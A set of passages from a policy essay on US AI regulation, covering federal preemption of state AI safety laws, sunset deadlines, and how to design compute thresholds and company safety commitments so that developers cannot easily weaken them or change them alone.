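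Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation complained to Roll Call that the draft turns a floor for state laws into a ceiling. Another critic, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, said a national standard should protect people at least as much as the laws it displaces. Trahan's office answered that the state safety laws would be "federalized" and that state attorneys general could still enforce the new standards.

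The three-year limit is meant to keep Congress involved, according to a question-and-answer document from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026). The history of the cybersecurity law is a reason to doubt that a deadline will do this. But a missed deadline would have a different effect here, because the draft would only stop states from enforcing their laws on model development, not repeal those laws. They would presumably apply again after the deadline, and companies that wanted to keep the preemption would have to win a vote.

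Congress could attach a short extension to each funding bill, as it did with the cybersecurity law, until three years became ten. Even three years is a long time in this field. Three years before the draft appeared, no AI company had published a safety framework.

The draft has not become law. In July 2026, Obernolte introduced a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its cosponsors. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, reports that the bill draws on the larger draft and includes audits and transparency reports for the leading developers. By mid-September, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, saw almost no chance that Congress would act on AI before the midterm elections.

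### What should be hard to change

A commitment should be hard to reverse when the people it restrains will be tempted to drop it, especially if dropping it would do lasting damage. The nonprofit's control of OpenAI clearly meets both conditions. A commitment should also be hard to reverse when others must spend heavily because of it, such as a company building defences for its model weights.

None of this applies strongly to a compute threshold. Better algorithms make any threshold out of date, and companies can adjust to a new one with enough notice.

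A law can make some of its parts easier to change than others. SB 53 makes its threshold hard to change but lets developers weaken their own safeguards immediately. It would be better to let an agency adjust the threshold and to make developers wait before weakening a safeguard.

The developer in the earlier example wants to skip a month of tests by outside biologists because a rival is about to launch. If the law required 60 days' public notice before a change took effect, dropping its promise would save no time, because the notice period would last longer than the tests. The developer could still give notice and correct a rule that had turned out to be pointless. Companies could strengthen a safeguard without notice, because the public doesn't need protection from that. OpenAI's agreement with California already requires advance notice of some changes.

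### Who should hold the power to change it

The party that a commitment restrains should not be able to loosen it alone. Anthropic's pledge to pause would have been more credible if the board had needed the consent, not just the advice, of the Long-Term Benefit Trust to drop it. Anthropic could still have changed the pledge by persuading the trustees. Escape clauses like the one in Anthropic's old policy are also safer if somebody outside the company has to confirm that the emergency is real.

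Callander recommends that legislators give one agency clear authority before the industry becomes powerful. If no agency is clearly in charge, companies can seek out the friendliest one. Callander suggests that finance might look very different if Congress had created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau before the abuses of the 2000s. But the industry may also win over its regulator, so Callander thinks legislators should choose the agency and its powers carefully.

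Callander wrote before the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can dismiss FTC commissioners without cause. Giving an American agency the power to change a rule may now largely mean giving that power to the president. Winter and Bullock would rely on oversight by elected officials, which is weak protection if the president abuses the power.

Legislators could let an agency raise or lower the compute threshold by at most a factor of three in any year, require it to publish its reasons, and allow companies and state attorneys general to challenge its decisions in court. Three maximum changes in the same direction would move the threshold 27-fold, which is enough to keep up with better algorithms. A president could still try to favour or punish one company by changing the threshold, but it would take years, and each change would be public.
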